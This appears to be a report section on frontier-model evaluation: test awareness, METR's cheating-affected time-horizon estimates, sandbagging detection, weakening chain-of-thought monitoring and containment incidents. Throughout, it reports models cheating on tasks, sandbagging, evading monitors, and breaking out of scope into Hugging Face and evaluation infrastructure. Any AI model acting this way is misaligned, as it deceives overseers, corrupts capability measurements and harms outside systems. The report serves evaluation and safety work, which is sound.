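Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, compared "thinking" and ordinary versions of three open-weight models. They told each model that it was helping a real user and gave it 240 prompts. The thinking versions' rate of classifying the interaction as a test was 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points higher. The two versions of each model also differ in training, so the extra reasoning may not be the only cause.

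Astra's rise from 41.1% to 50.6% is a cleaner comparison because only the effort setting changed. However, longer reasoning also gives a model more room to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway. Higher effort clearly goes with more *voiced* test recognition, but it is unclear whether it makes models recognize tests more often.

The evidence linking sandbagging to reasoning is indirect. Models that reason better underperform more readily when asked to, but none of these studies measured unprompted sandbagging at different effort settings. An evaluator who raises the effort to get a model's best performance should therefore record both performance and sandbagging at each setting.

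### What recognition does to a score

OpenAI found that, on hard hacking problems, much of Astra's reasoning about the test concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that concludes the task is impossible may give up, which lowers its score. But recognising a capture-the-flag challenge also gives a model good reason to keep looking, because these challenges contain a planted weakness. An attacker on a real network has no assurance that a weakness exists, so the score may overstate what the model would achieve there.

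Baek and colleagues suggest that models may also behave in ways they expect to interest researchers. If so, a test for misbehaviour could overestimate it. The effects may be small, however. Anthropic found that test awareness and reasoning about grading only modestly affected the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8.

Evaluators can estimate the effect of test recognition by repeating the analysis without the runs in which a model voiced awareness of being tested. In its coding simulation, OpenAI counted 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when it included only cases in which neither model voiced awareness. The comparison therefore doesn't seem to depend on voiced recognition, but this method can't exclude runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

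### Cheating, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in some cyber test runs without being prompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Stronger models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in training. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, so these attempts didn't necessarily inflate its results.

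In June 2026, cheating made one major evaluation almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

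| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption about those runs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | An honest attempt would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Honest attempts would have gone like the other runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | An honest attempt would have succeeded |

An invented example shows why different rules for counting cheating produce such different success rates. A model makes ten attempts at a 12-hour task. Two succeed honestly, two fail honestly and six cheat. The success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

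METR normally counts cheating as failure. A model then gets no credit for work it didn't do, but it is penalised if it cheats on tasks it could have solved. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's result of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol may really be no better than Opus 4.6 at these tasks, or it may just cheat more.

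A model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case discarding the runs where it cheated makes it look too strong. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the cheating demonstrates the capability being measured. Extracting a hidden answer takes some hacking skill, but it is weak evidence that a model can do 270 hours of software engineering. The 270-hour result is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

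METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as success. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have given a different horizon.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a direct measurement because the benchmark scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve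 METR's post, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Counting cheats as failures is risky when the claim is that a model falls below a capability threshold, because it assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating. It is usually better to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this when it found 11 unintended solutions by a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. With the leaks removed, eight of the 11 answers were still correct on the rerun, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 percentage points. Reruns cost much more on tasks that take days, and the model may find another loophole.

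### Reading the reasoning

In 2025, reading a model's reasoning was one of the best checks for both sandbagging and cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. In separate experiments, METR gave models clues to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always revealed that it had used the clue.

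This check has become less reliable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and includes less incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. Evaluators need the reasoning most when checking for sandbagging, because a deliberate failure and an honest mistake can look identical in the model's actions.

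These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so long, difficult tasks that require written reasoning should still leave evidence. But the range of tasks that need no written reasoning is growing. According to OpenAI, AISI's results suggest that the tasks Astra can do without it may have become about ten times longer.

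Models' written reasoning often doesn't reveal cheating either. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason at each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. Asking models afterwards didn't solve the problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Looking for patterns in the scores

Evaluators can also look for sandbagging by comparing results that should be similar. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 harmless programming tasks but only 35 of 100 hacking tasks that take people equally long. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, but refusals or a real weakness in hacking could, so evaluators have to rule those out before suspecting sandbagging.

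Comparing scores across effort levels works similarly. If a model's score stays flat as effort increases, but its predecessor's score rose, the model may be deliberately underperforming. It may also be hitting a cap, overthinking, or unable to do the tasks.

Changing the framing, for instance by telling the model it is in real use, helps detect sandbagging only if the model believes the framing. When Baek and colleagues did this, the models still classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as tests. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. If two framings give the same score, the model may not be sandbagging, or neither framing may have convinced it.

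Multiple-choice tests allow a stricter check. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes it from psychologists who test whether patients are faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 12 or lower would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tests, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

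Small language models told to underperform behaved differently, favouring certain answer positions regardless of the content. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F on 58% of questions. An unusual pattern of positions may therefore be a warning sign, but a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one would show neither pattern.

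A score well below the trend set by earlier models is another reason to investigate. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as on-trend. Its range was 75 to 350 minutes, so a model could have hidden half of its horizon without its score looking unusual. Comparing scores with the trend is more likely to reveal severe sandbagging than mild sandbagging, and a real slowdown in progress could also produce a low score.

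Fine-tuning on the task can recover a hidden capability, but it can also improve models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was. An evaluator who only needs to know the model's capability can accept the higher score without deciding whether the earlier failures were deliberate.

### Containing high-budget tests

Some cheating in 2026 reached systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cyber task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

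In both cases the task was very hard or impossible, and a larger budget gives a stuck model more time to look for a way around it. Checking that a task is solvable before running it for 50 million tokens therefore improves both safety and measurement.

In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated training and evaluation more strictly. It later began encrypting copies of the model and monitoring every Astra run that uses tools. The monitoring alerts people who can stop the run. A model must also pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally. OpenAI paused work that did not comply. AISI has also made its systems more secure.

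AISI tested whether Astra would attack out-of-scope targets, using other language models to simulate every tool result so that Astra could not reach a real network. Each run gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge and internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it.

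Clear instructions evidently help, but they aren't enough on their own in a large evaluation. At a rate of 2 in 500, the chance of at least one such attack in 1,000 runs is about 98%, so the isolation has to hold even when the model ignores its instructions.

Full simulation makes the test less realistic. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behavior. If the model attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will do no harm to real systems just because it believes it is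 in a test.
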